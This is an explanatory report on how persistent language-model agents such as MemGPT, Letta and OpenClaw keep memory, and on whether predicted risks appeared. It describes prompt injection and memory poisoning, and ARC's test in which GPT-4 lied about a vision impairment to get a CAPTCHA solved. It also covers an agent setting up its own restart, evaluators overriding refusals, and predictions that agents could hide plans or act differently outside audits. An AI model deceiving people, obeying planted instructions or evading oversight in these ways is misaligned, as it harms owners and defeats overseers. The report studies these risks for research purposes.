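# Persistent memory and long-running agents built on language model APIs: how they work and whether the predicted risks appeared

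## What a persistent agent is and how it came about

A persistent agent is a program that uses a large language model to do work for its owner and keeps information from one task to the next, such as notes about the owner, a timetable, or the password to an email account. Developers reach models such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude through an API (application programming interface), a service that receives text from a program and sends text back. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the persistence comes entirely from ordinary software around it. Open-source projects have built such software since 2023, and the best known of them, OpenClaw, reached a mass audience in early 2026.

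### The stateless call

OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". A chat program therefore makes the model appear to remember a conversation by resending the transcript with each new message. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a program sends "Hello, Claude" and the model answers "Hello!". The request contains 12 input tokens, the units (often short words or pieces of words) in which models read and write. When the user then asks for a description of language models, the program sends the greeting, the model's reply and the new question together, for a total of 30 input tokens. If it had sent only the question, the model could still have answered, but it would have had no record of the greeting.

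The model therefore has no record of its own to check the transcript against. According to Anthropic's guide, the earlier replies need not have come from Claude, and developers may write them themselves. The conversation's history is whatever text the program supplies. This matters a good deal when the history comes from a file that other people's text can get into, though it hardly matters in a chat window.

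Vendors now offer to store the transcript on their own servers. The model still has to process it with every new request, and OpenAI bills all the earlier input in a stored chain again each time.

The context window limits how much can be resent. It is the largest number of tokens that one request can use, counting the input, the answer and any reasoning the model writes out. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) expresses this limit as a number of chat messages, using figures from January 2024. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and 50 tokens per message, the original GPT-4 had room for about 140 messages and GPT-4 Turbo for about 2,600. Windows have grown since, but agents fill them much faster than people chatting do, because web pages, documents and program output also take up space.

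Resending also costs money. If every exchange adds *k* tokens, the *n*th request carries about *nk* tokens and the first *n* requests together carry about *kn*²/2, so doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the text to process. Providers reduce the cost by caching the unchanged beginning of a prompt. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company Manus feeds its agents around 100 tokens for every token they write, and pays about a tenth of the normal price for the cached ones. Even so, nobody can run an agent for months by resending everything, so something has to choose what to keep.

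### Tool calls and the harness

A model produces only text, so it needs tool calls to act on anything. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the process into five steps. First, the application sends the model a request that includes a list of tools, such as get_weather, which takes a location. Second, if the request is about the weather in Paris, the model replies with structured text that names the tool and gives "Paris" as the location. Third, the application runs the code for that tool, though it could also refuse. Fourth, the application sends a second request containing everything so far plus the result, 25 degrees. Fifth, the model either writes its answer or calls another tool. The system becomes an agent when its tools can do things like send email or run commands on a computer, and the steps repeat until the model stops calling tools.

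The software that runs this loop is the agent harness. Liu gives it four jobs: to check the model's output before any outside action is taken, to keep state between model calls, to limit which actions the model may take, and to store memory, observations and the means of recovery outside the model. The harness affects results as well as safety. Liu cites WildClawBench, a benchmark that holds the tasks and files constant and varies the harness, as evidence that changing only the harness can change how a task turns out. When an agent fails, the fault may therefore lie in the model or in the harness, and it is rarely clear which from a headline about "the AI".

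Sources can disagree even on basic facts about harnesses, such as whether OpenClaw limits how many times its loop may run. Liu writes that every harness in the comparison, including OpenClaw, has such a limit. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) write in *ASTELD*, a classification of agent systems with OpenClaw as its case study, that OpenClaw's default settings let the loop run indefinitely.

A model, a harness and some tools make a one-session agent. It can work for hours and do serious damage in that time, such as deleting the wrong folder or emailing the wrong person. Once the session ends, later sessions don't use its transcript. Any claim that persistence caused a harm has to be tested by comparing the persistent agent with a one-session agent that has the same tools.

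### Three additions

Stored memory, wake-ups without a request and standing credentials turn a one-session agent into a persistent one. None of them alters the model.

Stored memory is text or data that the harness saves outside the model and puts back into the prompt in a later session. This works like resending earlier messages within a conversation, except that more time passes and the prompt includes only a selection, because the whole history won't fit. OpenClaw keeps much of its memory in a folder of plain text files.

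A persistent agent can run without a request from its owner. A timer or other trigger in the harness starts the run, not a decision by the model. When the trigger fires, the harness writes a prompt, such as an instruction to look through the pending tasks, and sends it to the model. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a paper on attacks against personal agents, calls this background execution. According to the paper, a background run has the same stored state and tools as a run the user started, but the two differ in what triggers them and what the user can observe.

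Standing credentials are the passwords, keys and login tokens that the harness keeps so that the agent can open its owner's mailbox tomorrow without the owner logging in again. The model does not need to see them, as long as the email tool works when the model calls it.

A product may have some of these without the others. A chat assistant that remembers a user's allergies has only memory. A script that has a model summarise the inbox at seven each morning and saves nothing between runs has wake-ups and credentials but no memory. A coding agent with lasting access to a company's repositories may run only when a developer types a command.

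*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, divides persistence more finely, into six kinds. One example is Generative Agents, an experiment in which 25 simulated characters kept memories and planned their days in a game-like town, but had no access to real accounts. The review argues that durable permissions carry a qualitatively different risk from durable memory, because an agent that can repeatedly change live systems may keep doing so after the policy has changed or the assumption behind the permission has expired. That seems right, though memory, access and a timer also increase the risks of one another. A false memory that would produce only a wrong answer in an agent without access may cause an agent with access and a timer to make a wrong payment overnight.

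Researchers have not settled on one definition of a persistent agent. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists persistent memory, tool use and a connection to messaging apps as the core features these systems share. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* lists persistent state, the two ways of starting a run, and a conversational interface. Neither lists credentials separately, although much of the possible damage depends on them. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) focuses on state, particularly whether a stored item is still current, where it came from, and whether it should influence a given action. In the narrower sense, an always-on agent is one whose harness runs continuously and can start work without a new request from its owner, so an agent can have years of memory without being always-on.

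### Prompt injection

Agents built on language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that recurs throughout this report and does not depend on persistence. In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its owner had given them. This can happen because the model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of text. Vendors label the parts (this comes from the developer, this from a tool) and train models to respect the labels, but training does not guarantee that they will. If a web page or an email contains a sentence such as "forward the last ten messages to this address", the model may treat it as an order. Li and colleagues also use the term for malicious instructions that a user types in directly, but the hidden kind is the greater worry for an agent acting on its owner's behalf, because the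 owner has done nothing wrong and may never see the text. They describe the danger as greatest where an agent has private data, reads content from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. A planted sentence can then get around the agent's permissions, whereas in a plain chatbot it might only produce a rude reply. A one-session agent with an email tool already meets all three conditions. Persistence can make the attack last longer, because the planted sentence may end up in memory. It can also extend the attack's reach and mean that the agent reads the sentence while its owner is asleep.

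### The open projects

The first open agents to attract wide attention appeared in spring 2023. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March. It took a goal in plain language, broke it into smaller tasks and worked through them with tools for browsing the web and managing files. BabyAGI, a short script by Yohei Nakajima that had a model work through a to-do list and keep adding to it, appeared at about the same time. Both showed that a loop around a model was easy to write, but models of that period were poor at staying useful inside one. Liu quotes results from two benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and tool use, a GPT-4 system with plugins got 15% right, while people got 92%. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the best GPT-4 agent completed about 14%, while people completed 78%.

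MemGPT followed in October 2023, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. It let a model manage its own memory by moving text in and out of its context window. Timed events also let it run "unprompted", in the paper's word. MemGPT therefore combined two of the three additions more than two years before OpenClaw became famous. Packer and colleagues tested it on long conversations and document analysis, and it did not need access to anyone's accounts. The project was renamed Letta on 23 September 2024, according to *Letta (formerly MemGPT)*, a summary by the consultancy noze. It became the basis of a company of the same name, and its code remained open.

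OpenClaw began as a side project of the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, who first published it as Warelay on 24 November 2025. It became CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot in early January 2026. Anthropic then complained that the name was too close to its trademark, and Steinberger switched to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw two or three days later. (Li and colleagues, like many accounts, start the project's history at Clawdbot.) In its early form it ran on the owner's Mac, took instructions over WhatsApp and carried them out with shell commands and file operations. Little of this was new in principle, but OpenClaw was new in combining these abilities, with access to the owner's own machine and accounts, in a package that people who do not program could install and talk to from a phone.

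Imitators followed within days. Li and colleagues count more than 50 derivatives in three months, from stripped-down rewrites such as NanoClaw to corporate versions from Tencent and others. Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the project. In March the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several local governments announced support for an industry around it.

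Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is the closest rival in Li and colleagues' comparison. It also has persistent memory, but it typically runs on a server instead of the owner's laptop and has a built-in learning loop. According to Liu, it also records its runs in a form developers can use to train models. OpenClaw 2.0, officially version 2026.8.1, came out on 30 August 2026 with easier installation, a new interface and sessions that several people can share.

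People usually measure OpenClaw's popularity by its stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. On 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks (copies made by other developers to work on). Li and colleagues report 250,829 stars the next day, which put it ahead of every other software project on the site, and more than 360,000 in late April. The earliest counts are less consistent. IBM reported over 100,000 stars at the end of January, but Li and colleagues report that the project gained some 60,000 in the four days to 2 February and reached 100,000 only after twelve days.

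A star is a one-click bookmark, and it doesn't show whether the person installed the software or kept it running. When Li and colleagues compared OpenClaw with LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, LangGraph had about 30,000 stars and some 400 companies using it in production, but they found no Fortune 500 customers for OpenClaw. Counts of running agents would be far more useful, but the available ones are unreliable. Drawing on outside trackers, Li and colleagues report over 500,000 running copies of OpenClaw as of April 2026, and about 500,000 copies reachable from the open internet in late March. If both figures were right, nearly every copy would have been exposed. More probably, both come from similar internet scans, which cannot detect a copy behind a home router, so the true number of running agents is unknown.

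## What was predicted about persistence, and by whom

Most people who wrote about the dangers of AI before 2025 worried about what a system might plan and whom it might persuade, and they discussed memory mainly as an aid to planning. The fullest arguments about memory itself date from 2025, more than a year after MemGPT appeared and before OpenClaw existed.

### Resetting an oracle

An oracle AI is a hypothetical system that may be far more intelligent than people but can only answer questions. Its builders keep it in a "box", meaning that it controls no machinery and exchanges only text with the outside world. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the best-known analysis of the idea, *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, covers the precautions more briefly.

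One of these precautions is to reset the oracle after each run. It is listed first in a group of lesser measures, before running the oracle inside layers of simulated computers and limiting what people tell it. The companion paper justifies the reset in half a sentence, on the grounds that it prevents "certain types of long term plans" from emerging. Persuasion gets far more space. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had played a boxed AI in role-playing experiments, and in three of five attempts he persuaded the human gatekeeper to let him out. A reset would not stop an oracle that could do this in a single conversation.

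Resetting an oracle between questions may prevent only certain types of plan spread over many questions. The case for resetting assumes that such a plan needs a record of its progress, but the people asking the questions remember the answers and may put parts of them into the next question. An oracle restarted from the same state may also reason the same way each time, and so push in one direction without any record of having done so before.

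A stateless call to a language model resembles an oracle that its owner resets after every question, and a harness with stored memory removes that reset. The literature on AI boxing therefore gave a reason to be wary of persistent agents, but it was a weak one and concerned superintelligent systems with their own aims.

### Memory without long-term aims

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a safety result for BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a boxed agent that keeps its memory. BoMAI learns by reinforcement, receiving a numerical reward after each action and choosing the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The usual worry about such agents is that a sufficiently capable one could get more reward by seizing control of the reward than by doing its task.

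BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. An episode has *m* steps. In each step the agent prints some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns 0. At step *j* of episode *i*, the agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

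*r*(*i*, *j*) + *r*(*i*, *j*+1) + … + *r*(*i*, *m*−1),

where *r*(*i*, *j*) is the reward at that step. Rewards from later episodes do not appear in the sum.

Suppose one answer would earn a reward of 0.6 in the current episode, while another would earn 0.5 but persuade the operator to leave and arrange maximum rewards in every later episode. An agent that maximizes its total reward over its whole life would choose the second answer, but BoMAI would choose the first because it counts only the current episode's rewards. BoMAI can influence the outside world only through an operator who leaves the room, and by then the operator has given all of the episode's rewards, so power in the outside world cannot increase them.

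BoMAI keeps every action, observation and reward from all its earlier episodes, and at the start of each new episode it uses this history to pick the most probable model of how the world works. Its safety comes from which rewards it counts. The design separates long memory from long-term aims, which people often treat as one danger.

After the operator enters a reward, the number is stored in the computer's memory. The agent might settle on a model of the world in which the stored number is the real reward, which would give it a reason to get somebody to tamper with the computer after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with it, the past data fit this model as well as one in which the real reward is the number the operator entered. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs *ℓ* memory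 cells gets a starting weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. Tracking the outside world as well as the room should take extra cells, so a small *β* counts heavily against models that do it. Cohen and colleagues prove that as *β* approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches one.

Cohen and colleagues assume that this "should take extra cells", and their evidence is slight. They looked at agents with above-median scores on OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, and found that the agents' memory use grew with the size of the environment. They also assume that the true description of the world is among the models the agent considers, which makes the algorithm impossible to run, as they acknowledge. The guarantee applies only in the long run, so it does not cover the early episodes.

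An agent with an email account meets none of these conditions. Its messages leave the "room" during a run, and their effects can come back before the run ends. No one has proved, either, that training makes a language model indifferent to what happens after a session. The theorem is not evidence about how OpenClaw will behave, but it does suggest asking, after any incident with a persistent agent, whether the agent did something in one session for the sake of a later one or a stored note simply turned up in the wrong place. Only the first would be the kind of long-term planning feared in the boxing literature.

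### Long-term plans and self-replication

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model in March 2023, lists the ability "to create and act on long-term plans" among the most worrying capabilities that might emerge in more powerful models, alongside gathering power and resources. According to a footnote, a system will fail at its goal if it does not last long enough to reach it or cannot get the minimum resources for it, even if the goal has nothing to do with survival. A system that plans well may therefore protect itself as a means to almost any goal.

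The argument assumes a system that plans towards a goal over time and accounts for its own shutdown in those plans. A model that answers one request and stops barely fits this description. A persistent agent with a task lasting weeks fits it better, but it could still follow its instructions without ever considering whether it will keep running.

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, early access to GPT-4 to look for signs of such behaviour. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for a language model API, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. ARC found the early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.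 In the best-known episode, which took place within one short task, the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

ARC did not test the final version of GPT-4. OpenAI lists that version's longer context length among the improvements relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. This is about as close as the system card comes to treating memory as a danger. Its privacy section even presents longer context and better retrieval as possible safeguards, because the model would rely more on information the user supplies and less on what it learned in training. The card does not discuss what would happen if user-supplied information accumulated in storage for years.

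Later in 2023, ARC's evaluation team published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues). It defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an agent's combined ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change strategy when one fails. The team worried about what many copies could do with years of running time. They built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and ran each agent once on each of 12 tasks they considered easier than full replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

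One of the easy tasks was to search a computer's files for the password to an email account. A harder task, which bears directly on persistence, was for the agent to make sure that its own harness would restart within five minutes if the server rebooted or the program crashed. A Claude agent installed cron, a standard program for running commands on a schedule, and wrote a restart script. But it guessed the harness's location incorrectly instead of looking for it. It then tried to test the script by killing the harness. This would have shut the agent down, but for technical reasons the researchers had put only a simulated harness on that machine.

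An agent whose harness includes a timer does not have to pass this test, because the developers have solved the problem for it. That makes the 2023 failures less reassuring than they may have seemed at the time. Even then, the evaluators wrote that their tests could not rule out replication by near-future agents, and they found that the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than a pre-release version.

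The study deliberately measured only what agents were able to do, not what they were inclined to do. When an agent refused a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with something like "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let it continue. In one attempted phishing attack, the overseer did this ten times, replacing about 6% of the agent's actions. Kinniment and colleagues had good reason to override refusals, since a thief with a stolen model could remove them too. But an agent that sets up its own restart because researchers told it to hasn't shown any tendency to keep itself running.

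### Two arguments about memory itself

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) is about memory and treats planning as one of its uses. Chad DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, borrowed the term "episodic memory" from psychology. It means memory of events one took part in, such as a trip to Paris, as opposed to memory of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He expected agents to acquire something that works the same way, and he wanted researchers to study the consequences while the designs could still be changed.

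DeChant lists deception first among the risks. An agent can deny everything without any memory, but to deceive people about a plan with several stages, it has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told them. As evidence, he cites a simulation in which researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to do something illegal. The model engaged in strategic deception about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. DeChant calls the scratchpad a crude form of memory, but it held reasoning only within a single run, and the extra room to think might account for the whole difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about memory that lasts between sessions.

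He also expects memory to make agents better informed about their own situation. An agent that remembers its past work could learn when safety audits usually happen and what they contain, and then behave differently at other times. This prediction depends more clearly on persistence, because a model can't detect a monthly pattern within one session, although it might still recognise a particular test from its wording.

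Agents may also use their memories in ways that nobody foresaw. DeChant imagines a household robot that once saw its owner borrow sugar from the neighbour's flat. Asked to bake cookies, it lets itself in and takes some, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. He connects this with a known weakness of language models, whose safety training can fail when a prompt contains enough examples of bad behaviour. Recalled episodes could have the same effect, he writes, whether they come together by accident or through the efforts of "a bad actor". This is the idea behind memory poisoning, but DeChant was thinking of examples that a model imitates. An attacker may find it simpler to plant a false fact or an instruction.

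The remaining risk is that an agent remembers and passes on information its user would rather it forgot. One member of a household might use a robot's memories to spy on the others, a company might collect commercially useful facts about its customers, and a government might search an agent's memories for signs of political organising. He does not discuss stored passwords, which can do damage faster than any of these if leaked.

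DeChant sees benefits in memory too. When agents work unobserved for long periods, people will need to rely on the agents' own records to find out what happened, and explaining why an agent did something requires an accurate record of what it did. Owners could also shape an agent's future behaviour by adding good episodes to its memory and deleting bad ones. His most original point is that whoever manages an agent's memory can withhold the agent's own history from it, including any record of past audits. General knowledge is hard to keep from an agent that can search the internet, but the agent's history is not on the internet.

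DeChant proposes four conditions for these benefits: people should be able to interpret the memories, users should be able to add and delete them, the memories should be separable from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The last condition is there because an agent judged by its own records might find it easier to improve the records than the work. MemGPT had already gone against that condition in 2023 by having the model manage its own memory. DeChant admits some tension between barring the agent from changing memories and making it easy for users to add or delete them. He also acknowledges that memories have to be edited when they are created. An agent that writes its own memories may produce a useful log, but people can trust that log only as much as they trust the agent.

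A few months later, in April 2025, Seth Herd, who writes about aligning AI systems with human intentions, made a different argument in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025). Herd held that an agent's values can change in effect even if its underlying goals stay the same, because its beliefs determine how it applies those goals.

Herd predicts that developers will give their agents memory for economic reasons. He compares a model without memory to a person with severe amnesia, who could follow written instructions in an office but would be hard to employ because they would never learn the quirks of the job. An agent with memory will then store what it works out. Most of this will be harmless, such as which folder the reports go in, but an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might also store the conclusion that some AI systems count as people.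 It would then apply its values very differently, even though their wording had not changed. Herd doubts that developers can block this kind of learning without blocking the useful kind.

The first step has held up well, since persistent agents have spread. The later steps were much less certain when Herd wrote. He knew of no agent with the kind of memory he had in mind, because developers still directed what their agents learned and the agents were too unreliable to direct it themselves. He acknowledged that his evidence was anecdotal. Some ChatGPT users had reported a persona, often called Nova, that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and people speculated that ChatGPT's memory feature contributed to it. Long conversations between models had also produced extreme statements of values, but those conversations needed no stored memory, so if anything they are evidence against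 blaming persistence.

How worrying the prediction is depends on how the memory works. Herd considers three methods: managing the context window, retrieving stored text, and fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. A commenter on the essay noted that ChatGPT's memory feature, released that month, either had access to something from an earlier chat or didn't, with nothing in between, which pointed to retrieval. If an agent's troublesome belief is a piece of retrieved text, somebody can delete it and keep the original model, whereas a belief learned through fine-tuning has no single entry to delete.

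The prediction is also in danger of being impossible to refute. Any useful memory changes what an agent does, and Herd allows that the changes might make an agent's values more coherent, for better or worse. A fair test has to look for something narrower, such as a change in whom the agent will help or what it will refuse, in an agent that chooses for itself what to store. Herd suggested running such tests in simple text-based worlds, where the agents would not need to be very competent. (Researchers have since done experiments on drift, which a later section describes.)

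In May 2025, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, described a related threat in which misaligned values spread through the long-term memories of deployed systems.

### The case for readable and bounded agents

In August 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that language agents are much easier to align than systems whose goals are hidden in the weights of a neural network. They define a language agent as a program that calls a language model repeatedly and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in ordinary files. Their main example is Generative Agents, a simulated town where a program feeds each character's important memories back to the model to plan the next day.

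They point to three familiar problems. First, it is hard to write a reward that captures what one wants. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. Second, a system can learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. In a simple game, an agent that had learned to collect apples and pick up shields against monsters kept collecting shields when there were no monsters. Third, people cannot easily tell why a neural network did what it did. With a language agent, the designer can write "stack the red brick on the blue one" and rely on the model to understand it. The designer can also write down the goal separately from the means, and read the agent's stored beliefs and plans to find out why it acted.

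Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the arrival of language agents should lower the risk of losing control over advanced AI by roughly a factor of ten, from about 10% to around 1%. The starting figure comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the risk into steps. Assuming such AI exists, he gave the steps probabilities of 0.4, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.95, which multiply to about 10%. The argument that language agents lower the risk is more convincing than the estimate of how much they lower it.

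One reason for doubt is in their own paper. They mention InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that was supposed to give helpful answers to harmless questions but explained how to steal without getting caught. A language agent relies on a similarly trained model to interpret its written goals. If that model has learned something slightly wrong, the error will not be visible in the goal file, even if the goals are clearly written.

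The argument is stronger on hidden plans. The model behind a language agent starts every call afresh, so a plan can outlast a session only if the model saves it in the files. To keep the plan hidden, the model would have to write a note that a later call would find and act on but a person reading the file would miss. That looks considerably harder than hiding a plan that is never written down. But this difficulty only helps if a person reads the files, and an agent that runs for months may write far more than its owner will read.

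An owner can correct an agent's false belief by changing one sentence in its memory file, but anyone else who gets a sentence into the file can corrupt the agent's beliefs just as easily. In a later reply to a critic, Kirk-Giannini clarifies that the original claim concerns catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system, not those in which somebody misuses one. This is a reasonable limit for a paper about existential risk, but it means that a successful attack on an agent's memory would not refute the paper, even if the readable files praised in it made the attack easy.

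In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI could consist of many services rather than a single agent with lasting goals. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited resources and then finish. People could combine these services to do almost any kind of work, including developing better services, without giving any of them long-term aims.

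A stateless call fits Drexler's description fairly well, and much of ordinary AI use still looks like this. Drexler's argument assumes that people will be satisfied with it, which is doubtful. Herd's comparison with amnesia suggests that they won't, since it is tiresome to tell an assistant everything again each morning. Drexler's argument shows that persistent agents may be unnecessary, but people may still build them for convenience. The argument also includes no prediction of how such agents would behave.

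### Predictions that can be tested

Six claims from these texts are specific enough to compare with what happened. Showing that an effect is common requires incidents or measurements from agents in real use, because a laboratory demonstration can show only that the effect is possible. For the harms, the comparison is with an agent that has the same tools but runs for a single session.

Nobody seems to have predicted that owners would stop checking what their agents do. DeChant comes closest, but he says only that it will be impractical for people to watch everything an agent does. The Oxford group feared a different problem, that society might come to depend on an oracle so heavily that nobody would dare to switch it off.

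| Prediction | Source | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders corrupt the memory | DeChant, January 2025 | Text from an outsider gets into an agent's stored memory and changes what the agent does in a later session |
| Values shift as memories accumulate | Herd, April 2025 | With no attacker involved, an agent with a long memory differs from the same agent with an empty one in whom it will help or what it will refuse |
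| Agents use memory for hidden plans | DeChant, January 2025 | An agent stores notes that serve an aim its owner did not give it, acts on them in a later session and conceals this |
| Agents act to keep themselves running | OpenAI, March 2023 | An agent resists shutdown, or arranges its own restart or copying, when nobody has told it to |
| Stored private information leaks | DeChant, January 2025 | Something an agent stored in one session later reaches a person or organisation that its owner did not want to have it; a stolen password would go beyond what DeChant described |
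| Readable memory makes correction easy | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, August 2023 | Owners find a bad entry by reading the files, and deleting it restores the agent's earlier behaviour |

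## How MemGPT and Letta give a model long-term memory

Five of the six predictions concern what an agent stores, and whether they come true depends partly on how the storage works. MemGPT is a good starting point because it is simple, well documented and the direct ancestor of Letta. Packer and colleagues borrowed its central idea from operating systems. An operating system can run a program that needs more memory than the machine has by keeping most of the data on disk and copying pieces into main memory as the program needs them. MemGPT treats the context window as main memory and a database as the disk. The language model selects much of what to save and fetch, whereas an ordinary program leaves the moving of data to the operating system.

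### The prompt and the two stores

Every prompt that MemGPT builds has three parts. The first is a set of fixed instructions that explain the memory system and list the functions the model can call. The second is the working context, a block of text of limited size for the most important facts about the user and about the character the agent is playing. The model can't edit the instructions, but it can call functions to add or replace lines in the working context. The third is a queue of recent messages. The queue holds the conversation along with the model's function calls, their results and any warnings from the harness, so it fills faster than it would with the conversation alone.

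Two stores lie outside the prompt. Recall storage contains every message that has gone through the queue, and the harness writes to it automatically. Archival storage contains text that the model saves and uploaded documents. Nothing from either store enters the prompt until the model calls a search function, and the harness returns the results a page at a time so that they don't fill the context window. In the design that Packer and colleagues first described in October 2023, the model could search by date, by words or by embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so passages on similar subjects have similar numbers.

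A message that leaves the prompt remains in recall storage, so when a MemGPT agent seems to have forgotten something, the model usually either didn't search for it or didn't find it.

### What happens when the window fills up

A part of the harness called the queue manager adds each new message to the queue, sends the prompt to the model, and saves the message and the reply in recall storage. When the prompt passes a warning level (the paper suggests 70% of the window), the queue manager inserts a message telling the model that older messages will soon be removed. The model can then copy anything important into the working context or archival storage.

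When the context window reaches a second threshold, 100% full in the paper's example, the queue manager removes about half a window's worth of messages. It recursively summarizes the removed messages together with the previous summary, and puts the new summary at the front of the queue. This is an early form of compaction, in which a harness replaces older context with a shorter summary when the window fills up.

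Searching takes more than one turn, but by default MemGPT stops the model after a single function call. To get another turn, the model adds the flag `request_heartbeat=true` to its call. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the queue and immediately calls the model again. Without the flag, the model does not run until the next event, such as a user's message or a timer. (A heartbeat in MemGPT is only a request to continue, while in later agents it is a timed wake-up at which the agent checks for anything to do.) The harness also checks each call before running it and returns any error message to the model, which can then try again.

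### A remark and its retrieval four months later

An example from the paper, with token counts added, shows how the parts work together. Suppose the window holds 8,192 tokens, the fixed instructions take up 1,000, the working context 192, and each queue entry 50. On 12 October, in the tenth entry, the user mentions first meeting their boyfriend James at the Six Flags amusement park. The prompt is now 1,000 + 192 + 10 × 50 = 1,692 tokens long.

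The 91st entry brings the prompt to 5,742 tokens, past the warning level of 5,734. The model then writes "Boyfriend named James" in the working context, but it doesn't save where the couple met. The 141st entry would bring the prompt to 8,242 tokens, which is too many. The queue manager removes the oldest 82 entries, or 4,100 tokens, and adds a summary of, say, 200 tokens. That leaves 59 entries and a prompt of 4,342 tokens. A real program has to do this slightly earlier, to leave room for the model's reply. The remark about Six Flags is no longer in the prompt, and the summary may well omit it.

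On 7 February the user says they went to Six Flags for their birthday. The model searches recall storage for "six flags" and requests another turn. The harness finds three messages, including the one from October, and adds them to the queue. On its next turn the model asks whether the user went with James and mentions that the two met there.

The search might add 150 tokens to the prompt. If the queue had gained 20 entries a day, the full history would have reached about 118,000 tokens by then, more than 14 times the window size. But the model had to start the search itself, and the search had to match the old message. If the October message had called the place "the theme park", a text search for "six flags" would have missed it, although an embedding search might have found it.

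### The paper's experiments

The experiments used the 2023 models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. In the main test, an agent had to answer a question about an earlier conversation, such as where two people had lunch after surfing. The conversations came from an existing dataset in which people played assigned characters over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. One language model wrote the questions and another judged the answers. Models using MemGPT could search the full text of the five sessions, while models without it saw a summary.

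In the February 2024 version of the paper, MemGPT raised GPT-4's accuracy from 32.1% to 92.5%, GPT-4 Turbo's from 35.3% to 93.4%, and GPT-3.5's from 38.7% to 66.9%. These gains look inflated because Packer and colleagues told the models without MemGPT to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked information, but told MemGPT to give its best guess. The "NO ANSWER" instruction may explain why GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 when neither used MemGPT, since a stronger model may be better at recognising that a summary doesn't contain the answer.

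The October 2023 version included a harder comparison, in which GPT-4 was given a summary of the first four sessions and the full text of the fifth. GPT-4 scored 79.2% this way, compared with 63.0% when it had only a summary of all five sessions. MemGPT scored 82.4%, about three points higher than the better GPT-4 result. Neither version included a test of the simplest alternative, putting all five sessions in the prompt. At 50 tokens per message, they would come to about 3,000 tokens, which fits easily in GPT-4's window. The test shows that a model could use a search function to find details missing from a summary, but not that these conversations needed MemGPT.

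In a smaller test, the agent had to open a new conversation by drawing on what it knew about the user. Packer and colleagues measured how similar each opener was to the user's known traits. MemGPT's openers scored 0.817, close to the 0.823 for openers written by people. Without the working context, which keeps facts about the user in the prompt, the score fell to 0.749. Recall storage still contained every earlier message, but the score fell because MemGPT generally didn't search it before greeting someone.

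MemGPT had mixed results when answering questions from documents. The researchers gave it 50 factual questions and a copy of Wikipedia from late 2018. The comparison models received a fixed number of search results, so they couldn't answer if the right article wasn't among them. MemGPT could keep requesting more pages, but it often stopped before reaching the right article. In the first version of the paper, it sometimes asked the user to narrow the search, which the researchers counted as a failure because nobody was there to answer. In that version, MemGPT scored lower on average than GPT-4 alone, partly because its instructions took up space that could have held documents. But its accuracy didn't fall as the number of documents grew beyond what its context window could hold.

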